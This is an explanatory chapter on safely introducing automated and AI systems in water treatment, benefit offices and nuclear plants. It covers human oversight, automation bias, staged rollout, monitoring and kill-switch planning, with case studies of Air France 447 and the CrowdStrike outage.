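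A neural network that controls chlorine dosing could be small enough to verify. Engineers might prove that it never requests more than 4 milligrams per litre for any flow and sensor reading in the permitted range. But a simple limiter on the pump enforces the same rule without any proof about the network. It is harder to state mathematically that the dose is right for the water in the pipe, because nobody has an exact formula for the right dose. This problem is extreme for LLMs, since there is no mathematical definition of a fair summary of a benefit claim.

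A proof also covers only a description of the system and its surroundings. For example, a correct proof about the controller assumes that the flow meter works. Littlewood and Strigini described this limitation for ordinary software in 1993, and better proof tools don't remove it. The proof would still be useful, because the cut-off has to act less often when the controller provably stays within its limits.

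The nuclear industry has tried writing a safety case for AI in RegLab, an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in which regulators, plant operators and technology companies work through a hypothetical project together. The first full cycle, in 2025, concerned AI that watches live plant data for signs of trouble. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants wrote a mock safety and security case and examined it over two workshops.

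Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project concluded that explainable AI output is not enough where the consequences for safety are serious, because an explanation can be clear and wrong. They also wanted independent layers of protection, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model and preventing the AI from operating outside the conditions in its training data. The agency's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, adds that a safety case needs representative, well-governed data, for which a large volume of data is no substitute. It also calls for standards on verifying AI.

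RegLab measured no failure rates, and the system in its example monitored a plant but did not control it. It is valuable because people with different interests agreed. Operators and suppliers would gain most from relaxed requirements, but the group still called for diverse and redundant barriers when it considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

### Safety documents written by AI

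AI can also write the safety case. In March 2026 the United States announced a demonstration in which Everstar's AI tool Gordian turned an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that the tool produced 208 pages in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The tool also listed information missing from the source documents. An expert reviewed the result and praised its quality and rigour.

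Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives a more modest picture. The 208 pages were a single chapter, which the reviewer judged to be about what is expected of a "Revision 0", or first draft. The tool also needed to get better at distinguishing a safety limit from a normal operating range. Confusing the two could be serious at the water plant, where ordinary doses run from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre and the limit is 4. An engineer relying on a document that gave 4 as an ordinary dose might let the controller run with no margin.

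Four months before the announcement, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) objected to the whole approach in *Fission for Algorithms*. They argue mainly that licensing exists to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the documents are a means to this end. Engineers who write a safety case have to think through how the plant could fail, and may change the design as a result, but they can skip much of that work if they are given a finished draft.

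They also doubt that reviewers would catch the mistakes. An LLM can write convincing text with a subtle error or omission, and reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to overlook problems it fails to flag. Checking a draft thoroughly could take longer than writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a March 2025 NASA review that found no substantiated evidence that LLMs could appropriately produce arguments for safety cases, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the work.

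Some of their evidence is out of date because current models are far more capable. They cite models that answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy, because reading even a perfect document would not teach the plant's engineers what they would have learned by writing it.

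The Energy Department responds that experts do the design and validate the results, while AI speeds up the work. This answers part of the objection if the experts have enough time and find the errors. The published results don't show whether they do, because they compare drafting times but omit how long the review took and how many errors it missed. The department also plans to have an AI agent check drafts against the regulator's guidance. The agent may catch omissions, but it could make the same errors as the drafting model, as different language models often do.

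The dispute will continue, since OECD NEA (2025) lists the use of AI in developing safety cases among the topics for RegLab's 2026 and 2027 cycles. In the meantime, an institution can reasonably let AI collect evidence, check cross-references and look for gaps, while the engineers responsible for the plant write the argument. If it wants AI to draft any of the argument, it should first test its reviewers by inserting known errors in a draft and counting how many they find. If they find all of 30 inserted errors, the 3/n rule suggests that they miss no more than about one in ten errors of that kind.

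## Keeping people able to oversee and take over

The water utility can count an operator's test of the storage tank as protection only if the operator catches at least nine in ten overdoses. Other institutions assume something similar, usually without stating a number, when they promise that a human remains "in the loop". Whoever approves the system should ask what that person has to do and whether anyone has checked that people can do it.

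### Approving, supervising and taking over

People who oversee automated systems can have different jobs: an official approves each debt notice, an operator watches a chlorine controller and can stop it, and an engineer gets a call when the software cannot continue.

| | Approving each action | Supervising with a veto | Taking over when called |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Enough to examine the case | Enough to notice an error and stop it before it does harm | Enough to arrive, understand the situation and act |
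| **Information** | The evidence as well as the software's answer | Readings that don't come from the software | What failed, what the software last did, and the present state |
| **Skill** | Able to decide the case unaided | Able to recognise abnormal behaviour | Able to run the process by hand in bad conditions |
| **Authority** | May refuse without a penalty for slow work | May stop the system without asking anyone | May change settings and keep the software switched off |

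These jobs also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A distracted approver only delays a debt notice, because it isn't sent until it is signed, but a distracted supervisor lets every command through. If the job is to take over, nobody is in charge until the person arrives. When the NATS flight planning software stopped, the engineer who could fully restart it took more than three hours to reach the site.

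Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight, and argues that designers must build the person's role into a system from the start. Designers often consider that role last, after the displays and staffing are settled.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why people struggle in these jobs comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about process plants and aircraft, and her argument goes like this:

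1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate.
2. Most of what remains is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running.
3. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the fault or the correction caused the swing.
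4. Knowledge of the process fades too. People learn it by acting and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
5. Someone who has not been controlling the process has no detailed picture of its present state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
6. Watching a display doesn't fill the gap. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

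Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Alarms can monitor the system in place of operators, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A supervisor also has to judge the decisions of a machine that the institution installed because it decides better than people do. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If the chlorine controller uses twenty readings at once to set the dose, an operator can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the dose looks acceptable.

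The loss of skill may take years to show, because the first supervisors of an automated plant learned by running it manually. In 2026 Bye was still asking whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures. It argues that few of engineers' usual solutions would work without variation in how people work, though engineers often treat that variation as a fault to remove.

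### When automation reduces harm anyway

People also make mistakes at routine work, so automation may reduce total harm even if it makes takeovers worse. Suppose a manually run plant has ten minor errors in a decade, all of which automation would prevent. It also has two emergencies, in which operators fail one time in ten if they are in practice and one time in two if they are not. Automation then replaces ten minor errors and 0.2 failed emergencies with one failed emergency. If a failed emergency does *S* times as much harm as a minor error, automation reduces total harm when:

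S < 10 + 0.2 × S, which gives S < 12.5

The objection therefore holds when emergencies are not much worse than routine errors. That is plausible for licence renewals, where a failure mostly causes a backlog. A mass poisoning is far more than 12.5 times as bad as a slightly wrong dose, so at the water plant the objection holds only if equipment such as the cut-off can handle an emergency without a skilled operator.

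Workload also affects whether people perform better with automation. Bainbridge cites simulator experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. She accepts that some functions must not depend on a person. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the equipment should do it automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

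### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments on automation bias separate omission errors (missing what the machine did not flag) from commission errors (following its wrong advice).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students using a basic simulator, and half of them had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments did better, and their response rate was far higher.

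In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Because the same output can mislead both reviewers, an institution can't estimate the chance that both miss a problem by multiplying their individual miss rates.

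Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error among pilots used to highly automated cockpits, so the errors are not limited to students. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they had expected. After an incident, investigators should therefore rely on a log of what the screen showed rather than on the operator's memory.

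The same weakness appears in medicine. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from software made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms.

The aviation experiments are still relevant, even though they used much simpler software than today's AI. Better software makes fewer errors, so reviewers get less practice at finding them and have more reason to expect that the next answer is right. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot, especially in an LLM's fluent prose.

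### Seventy-two seconds a case

Even a reviewer with no automation bias needs time to check each decision. An official who must approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to read the software's summary and click a button, but not to open the payslips, check the dates and phone the claimant.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 a day, so 400 cases a day need nine people. If the software closes the cases where it finds no debt, leaving 50 a day, one reviewer has almost ten minutes for each. The office should still check a sample of the closed cases, because the software may have missed something in them.

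The software should also be unable to issue more decisions than reviewers have time to examine. Otherwise, when two reviewers are ill, the remaining staff will have to approve cases faster. A queue is better, provided that claimants keep receiving their existing payments while they wait.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Many laws accept automated decisions on the condition that a human reviews them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and papers on particular risk-scoring tools. Twenty, including the EU's data protection law, restrict decisions made "solely" by machine or add safeguards to them. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

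Green argues that none of these approaches reliably works. An agency can avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants. None of the policies that require "meaningful" human involvement defines that term.

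Green also argues that such rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change.

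Oversight rules can also shift blame from a system's suppliers and the officials who chose it to the people overseeing it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and both the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Senior officials had chosen to use the system even though the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Two findings weaken parts of this argument. Staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer can also help. Green acknowledges both findings and calls the possible improvement an open empirical question, but he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

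An institution can also restrict what an override may do. Many of the harmful overrides by judges made the outcome harsher. A benefit office could let any reviewer cancel a debt notice but require a new decision by someone else before increasing the debt. A water operator could be free to stop the chlorine pump but need a colleague's agreement to raise the cut-off limit. A mistaken override would then usually waste money or time but do little harm to anyone.

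Explanations are a less certain remedy. CISA advises industrial operators to request clear explanations of AI outputs so that people can check them, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A safer suggestion from CISA is to train staff to check the AI against independent evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

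Green still wants the software to be supervised, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve this justification before the system starts. This order is sensible because a reviewer cannot make up for an unlawful rule or a system that is usually wrong. The evidence supports Green's view that a reviewer alone is not sufficient protection, but it does not show that reviewers are useless when they have time, independent information and a measured success rate.

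### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the crew's attempt to take over failed within a minute.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. One copilot took the controls and raised the nose. |
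| 02:10:16 | The other copilot said that they had lost the speed readings. Neither called for the procedure for that fault. |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea. |

In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot must lower the nose to recover, but the copilot mostly kept raising it. The original fault made each speed display wrong for only about a minute at most, before the stall disrupted the readings again.

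The crew had poor information. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Guidance bars on the main displays disappeared and came back, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. Another alert had sounded for most of the time before the main stall warning. Adding alarms can make such confusion worse, as operators found at Three Mile Island in 1979.

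The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the angle readings as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

The crew had long experience but not the right practice. The copilot who was not flying had 6,547 flying hours, but the 39 hours he flew in the previous month included only two landings. Neither copilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude. They had done their simulator stall exercises at low altitude, and knew in advance what would happen.

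The BEA found weaknesses in the safety model as well as in the crew's actions. The model relied on pilots to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then apply the right procedure. In this accident, losing control of the flight path also made diagnosis impossible, so both safeguards failed from one cause. Crews in earlier incidents had failed to apply the same procedure, but their flights had stayed under control, so the industry considered the risk acceptable. The BEA recommended regular, compulsory practice in manual handling near and during a stall, including at high altitude.

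In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over a 2009 plane crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, as The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Whatever the final ruling, an institution should not expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the person it left in charge.

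### Checking that oversight works

An office can start by measuring how often reviewers override the software, but it also needs to know how often the software is wrong. Experienced staff can estimate this by deciding a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the software's answers. Suppose the software is wrong in 8 of 400 cases and the reviewer overrides it in 4, so the reviewer has caught at most half the errors. If only 2 of those overrides were right, the other 2 replaced correct decisions with wrong ones, and the office still has 8 wrong decisions. A target for overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

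Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often people catch them. The water utility could occasionally give an operator a tank sample with added chlorine, without warning. As with errors planted in a draft safety case, catching all 30 out of 30 would support the one-in-ten figure. At one sample a fortnight, the test would take over a year.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it, but Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, mixing good and bad AI advice to keep operators active. A doctored sample tests the operator without making the controller look worse. But operators will then see 26 planted overdoses a year and a real one only every two years, which probably makes them more alert than they would otherwise be, so the utility can rely on the results only while it continues the tests. In a benefit office, planted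 cases must be fictitious so that a missed error cannot harm a claimant.

Staff have to practise manual work as part of their normal schedule. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present, so staff may welcome the practice. At the water plant, an operator could set the dose by hand for half an hour with the cut-off still active. Simulator drills should include unexpected faults, because the Air France crew had practised a familiar scenario. Benefit reviewers can decide some cases each week before seeing the software's answer.

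The institution should also set a minimum number of qualified staff and decide what the system does when fewer are present. If the water plant falls below its minimum, it should switch to the conventional controller while someone is still there to supervise the change. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before leave and training. Staff must also be able to handle the work that arrives after a takeover. At NATS, staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, less than a tenth of the normal busy rate.

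Finally, the longest possible takeover must be shorter than the shortest time in which a fault could cause harm. At night, a faulty controller would need at least 15 minutes to reach a dangerous chlorine dose, because the pump's rate of change is limited. An operator could spend all of that time working out what is happening, so the utility should not rely on a person to catch the error at the pump.

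The storage tank allows more time. Suppose overdosed water takes at least four hours to pass through it, and operators test the incoming water every two hours. In the worst case, the overdose arrives just after a test:

120 minutes until the next test + 20 to test + 20 to repeat the test + 10 to close the outlet = 170 minutes

That leaves 70 minutes to spare. If the person who can close the outlet is on call an hour away, only ten minutes remain. If operators test every four hours, the total is 290 minutes, and customers drink the water before anyone closes the outlet. The utility would then have to test more often, fit an automatic valve, or stop counting the operator as protection. The last option makes the requirement on the cut-off ten times stricter.

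## Introducing, changing and withdrawing the system

The water utility now has a design, a way to test it and operators with enough time to step in. But connecting the learned controller to the pump straight away would expose customers' drinking water to any remaining faults. The utility should hand over control gradually and decide beforehand what would make it take control back.

### Four stages

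In shadow running, the software makes decisions from live data, but none of them takes effect. Next, it advises a person, who makes the decision. It then acts while someone watches and can stop it, and finally acts alone within fixed limits. CISA advises industrial operators to start testing before shadow running, first on equipment built for testing and then on realistic equipment outside the live plant.

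The utility's plan could look like this:

| Stage | What the controller does | It advances when | It goes back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 12 months | Calculates doses that nobody uses | It has commanded no dangerous dose through three storms and a dry spell, and would have saved 5 per cent of the chlorine without underdosing | It commands a dangerous dose; engineers correct the fault and restart the 12 months |
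| Advice, 3 months | Recommends a dose each hour for an operator to set | Operators have rejected all of 30 planted bad recommendations, the monitor has passed 30 tests and the cut-off 9,000 | Operators accept a planted error; the utility improves the display or the training and restarts the count |
| Supervised action, 6 months | Sets the dose while an operator watches, first on dry days, then at night, then in storms | Operators have switched to the conventional controller within five minutes in ten surprise drills | The cut-off has to act, or a drill takes too long |
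| Bounded independent action, 12 months at a time | Sets doses of 1 to 3 milligrams per litre at flows of 15 to 70 cubic metres a minute | The utility renews its permission each year | The flow leaves that range or too few qualified staff are present |

Shadow running shows how the controller copes with real storms and dirty sensors. Like a replay of stored data, it can't show how the controller responds to the effects of its own doses, so the utility should also connect the shadow controller to a simulated pump and pipe, fed with live data from the river. In the advice stage, the controller recommends a dose only once an hour, because nobody can approve a new one every minute. This is easier than the job it will eventually do, so supervised action is the first full test.

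Twelve clean months are enough only because this version of the design has a monitor as well as the cut-off. The utility assumes that the controller will command a dangerous dose once in two years on average. At that rate, the controller still has a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in the 21 months before it acts alone. The utility should expect this and write down its response beforehand, because a team that has spent 18 months on a project will be tempted to explain away a failure.

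After any dangerous command, the conventional controller should run the plant until engineers know the cause. If they have to change the learned controller, it goes back to shadow running. If the cause lies elsewhere, such as in how technicians clean the sensor, the learned controller can resume at the previous stage. It goes back to shadow running after two dangerous commands within 12 months, whatever the cause, because a controller as good as the utility assumes would give that many in only 9 per cent of years.

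A benefit office can use the same stages but has to move between them more slowly. If claimants have three months to appeal, the office learns little about its refusals until that period ends. It might begin with 50 claims a day in one town and wait for the appeals from those claims before adding a second town.

US rules are looser for pilots. OMB, the White House budget office, exempts them from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, which include testing before use and a route of appeal. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and people should be able to opt out where possible. But a wrong refusal does the same harm in a pilot as in a finished system. An agency that wants to learn how a system performs before its safeguards are ready should use shadow running, which affects nobody because the system's decisions are not carried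 out.

### When a change makes a new system

The evidence from those stages applies to only one version of the controller. Engineers can read a change to a few lines of ordinary software and see what else depends on it. Retraining a neural network can alter every number in it, so engineers can't assume that any part is unchanged.

Changing an LLM's prompt, the standing instructions an institution gives it, can have equally wide effects. If a benefit office adds a sentence telling the model to keep its summaries short, the model may start leaving out the payslip that explains a claimant's low income. A supplier can also replace the model without changing the product's name, which gives the office a new system even though the office changed nothing.

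Not every test has to start again, however.

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the chlorine controller | Its clean record | Simulation and all four stages |
| A new prompt or model in a benefit office | Error rates, overall and for each group of claimants | A fixed set of past cases, then shadow running on new claims |
| A different sensor on the chlorine cut-off | The cut-off's test record | All 9,000 tests of the chain from sensor to pump |
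| A new limit in a settings file | Tests that relied on the old limit | Tests just above and below the new limit, then release at one site |
| Water from a second river | The controller's record on the old water | Shadow running on the new mixture |

Because the cut-off is separate from the controller, retraining the controller doesn't change it. The 9,000 tests of the cut-off therefore don't need to be repeated, provided they cover the kinds of overdose that the retrained controller might command.

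An institution can detect an unannounced update by giving the software the same set of cases every morning and comparing the answers. If an update introduces errors in 1 per cent of cases, a set of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected case. An LLM's answers vary a little even without an update, so the institution has to measure that normal variation first.

A contract can also require the supplier to give notice. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, drafted such a clause in March 2026. Suppliers replacing a model would have had to offer the old and new versions together for 30 days if the new version was major, and 15 if it was minor, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Industry objected, and GSA issued a substantially revised clause for comment in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause,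 Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Thirty days is long enough to rerun a fixed set of cases, but the water plan needs a year of shadow running. The utility should therefore insist on a copy of the controller that runs at the plant and changes only when the utility decides.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which customers install on each computer to detect attacks. Its sensor runs partly in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

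CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection settings, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike regarded these settings as configuration data, not code.

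CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch that had existed for almost five months:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels between Windows programs. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests missed this because their settings accepted any value for input 21, so the sensor never had to look at it.
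3. CrowdStrike released four sets of settings in March and April. These also ignored input 21, and they worked.
4. On 19 July a new set required a particular value for input 21. The program that checks new settings approved it, because that program also assumed there were 21 inputs.
5. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, went past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

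CrowdStrike released the settings at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that they affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Withdrawing the settings didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Staff had to fix them by hand at first, and CrowdStrike introduced an automated method only on 22 July. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online a week later. The outage grounded flights, stopped some emergency calls from getting through and cost businesses more than $5 billion, according to members of Congress cited by The Washington Times (2024).

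Staged release would have prevented most of these crashes. If CrowdStrike had sent the settings to 1 per cent of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the other 8.4 million would have kept working. If it had started with its own computers, perhaps no customer would have noticed. Staged release would have worked even if nobody knew about input 21, just as NATS could have protected itself without predicting the problem with Devil's Lake.

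Staged release reveals only the faults that appear before the next group gets the update. The February version of the sensor contained the mismatch but went through a staged release without trouble, because the settings that would trigger it did not yet exist. Each later change to the settings needed its own staged release. A wrong rule in a benefit system would also pass through hourly stages unnoticed.

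Security companies have a reason to release updates quickly, since attackers exploit any delay. CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 sets of settings a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). Meyers, the company's senior vice president, told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that it was by then sending them to gradually larger groups of machines and letting customers control when they arrived. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) made gradual release a condition for security firms in its partner programme. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) recommends the same approach to software makers generally, and says they may need a way to halt a release in an emergency. A water utility or benefit office has less reason to hurry, since it rarely needs to update everything within an hour.

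### Monitoring

Accidents at the water plant should be far too rare to show whether the system is getting worse. A plant that poisoned its customers once in 100 years on average, a hundred times the acceptable rate, would still have a 90 per cent chance of poisoning no one in its first decade. The utility therefore has to count the events that come before an accident.

Near misses are the most useful warning signs. At the water plant they include commands that the monitor blocks, shutdowns by the cut-off and high readings in the storage tank. Suppose the monitor blocked an average of two commands a month during supervised action, most of them harmless. Six or more in one month would happen by chance about once in five years, so the utility could investigate any month with at least six.

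Comparing incoming data with the training data would miss some kinds of drift, such as that caused by ammonia in the river, so the utility should also send samples of the treated water to a laboratory.

Complaints arrive late, and some affected people never complain, but complaints can reveal errors that nobody thought to measure. Staff should record the cause of each complaint and the software version that decided the case, so that they can see when ten complaints about irregular wages share a cause. A change in the override rate is ambiguous. If officials used to overturn 4 per cent of decisions and now overturn 1 per cent, the software may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out which, officials could decide another sample of cases without seeing the software's answers.

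Introducing, changing and withdrawing the system all depend on good logs. CISA advises operators to give the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of a person or another machine.

Existing procedures may not require any of this monitoring. The US nuclear regulator reviewed its own guidance and identified 71 guides with possible gaps where operators might use AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). For example, initial test programmes may leave AI out, and some guides imply that a person will do something that software might now do.

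Incident reports should also go to a body independent of both the institution and its supplier. A utility whose controller commands a dangerous dose once in two years has few incidents to learn from. If 20 utilities run the same controller, they will see about ten such commands a year between them, and a body that receives all the reports can find a common cause and warn every utility. It can also judge incidents more freely than managers who promoted the system and want to present a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. OMB requires an independent review of a high-impact system's impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency. Aviation has a stronger arrangement in bodies such as the BEA, which publishes its findings.

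Staff will report more near misses if they don't expect punishment. CISA recommends reviews that look for causes without assigning blame, and points out that a near miss lets an organisation learn without suffering the full damage.

### Stopping and withdrawing

Institutions often plan a system's launch carefully but not its withdrawal. Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026) reports, from a survey of more than 200 government technology executives, that only 29 per cent of US federal agencies had a documented "kill switch" procedure for AI agents in March 2026. The figure probably overstates the gap somewhat, because only 37 per cent of agencies were piloting agents or had already introduced them, and some of the others had no agents to switch off. ServiceNow, which sells software for overseeing AI agents, sponsored the survey. Still, an agency should write the procedure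 before its first agent starts work.

The plan has to answer five questions:

| | Water utility | Benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may stop the system?** | Any operator on duty | Any team leader, and the head of appeals |
| **How quickly?** | Within one minute | No new decisions within an hour, no letters or deductions from that day |
| **What takes over?** | The conventional controller | Repeats of the last correct payment, with officials deciding new claims |
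| **Can people still do the work?** | Operators set the dose by hand for half an hour each shift | Officials decide some claims unaided each week and can read every file without the software |
| **What if the supplier leaves?** | The controller runs at the plant without the supplier's network | The office holds its own copies of the rules, data and decision records |

One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should need the agreement of someone outside the project. A needless stop wastes some chlorine or delays some claims. A system that nobody feels entitled to stop can go on doing harm for years, as Robodebt did after the first warnings that it was unlawful. In a Booz Allen survey of federal officials, 22 per cent said their organisations had not settled who is accountable when an AI agent causes a security incident, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Federal Agencies Deploy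 Agentic AI Faster Than They Can Secure It*. Staff in those organisations may also not know who can order a stop.

Stopping the software doesn't cancel the decisions it has already made. A benefit office may have thousands of wrong debt notices in the post and deductions scheduled for the next month. The office must suspend these as a group and find everyone affected, which it can do only if it has stored the software version and evidence used for each decision.

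Organisations can easily overestimate how much work their staff could do without the system. Suppose an office receives 400 claims a day and an official needs 20 minutes to decide one without software. Each official can decide 24 in an eight-hour day, so the office needs 17. If it has kept only five, they can decide 120 a day, and 5,600 claims will be waiting after four working weeks. The office can keep more staff, borrow trained people from elsewhere or agree on a simplified emergency payment, but it has to arrange any of these before the software fails.

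The supplier is unlikely to pay for the damage. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports that a judge later allowed Delta to pursue part of its claim but acknowledged that the contract limits CrowdStrike's liability. In the federal survey, only 44 per cent of agencies included liability clauses for AI suppliers in their contracts, according to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026).

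An agency can also lose a supplier whose product still works. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's products. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months, while FedScoop described a six-month phase-out for agencies already using the technology. Among other things, agencies used it to write analytical reports at the Commerce Department and summarise documents for the customs service. Staff could presumably do this work by other means for a while.

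Losing a chlorine controller would be harder to manage. CISA advises operators to negotiate control over when AI features can be switched off, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. These terms would keep the controller running for a time, but without the supplier nobody may be able to retrain it when the river changes. Under the utility's plan, a replacement would need 21 months to reach independent operation, so six months' notice would be too short. The utility therefore has to maintain the conventional controller and keep its operators in practice for as long as it uses the learned one.

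## Nuclear reactor control

A power reactor's protection system can only shut the reactor down and cool it. Separate, slower systems control its power and temperature, and developers mostly propose machine-learning software for these slower systems. Reactors had automatic protection long before anyone proposed running them with AI, so they have the longest record of keeping protection separate from control, as the water utility plans to do.

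### Fast shutdown

A typical protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors, power supply and logic. Each channel compares readings such as reactor power, pressure and water level with fixed limits. The reactor shuts down if any two channels detect a reading beyond its limit, an arrangement called two-out-of-four voting.

Voting among four channels, with two needed to trigger a shutdown, reduces both missed emergencies and needless shutdowns. The system misses a real emergency only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel fails to respond once in 100 times and the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. A single faulty channel can't cause a needless shutdown on its own. Technicians can take one channel out for repair, although the chance of missing an emergency then rises to about 3 in 10,000.

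The last step in an emergency shutdown is also simple. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The vote to shut down cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. A power cut has the same effect.

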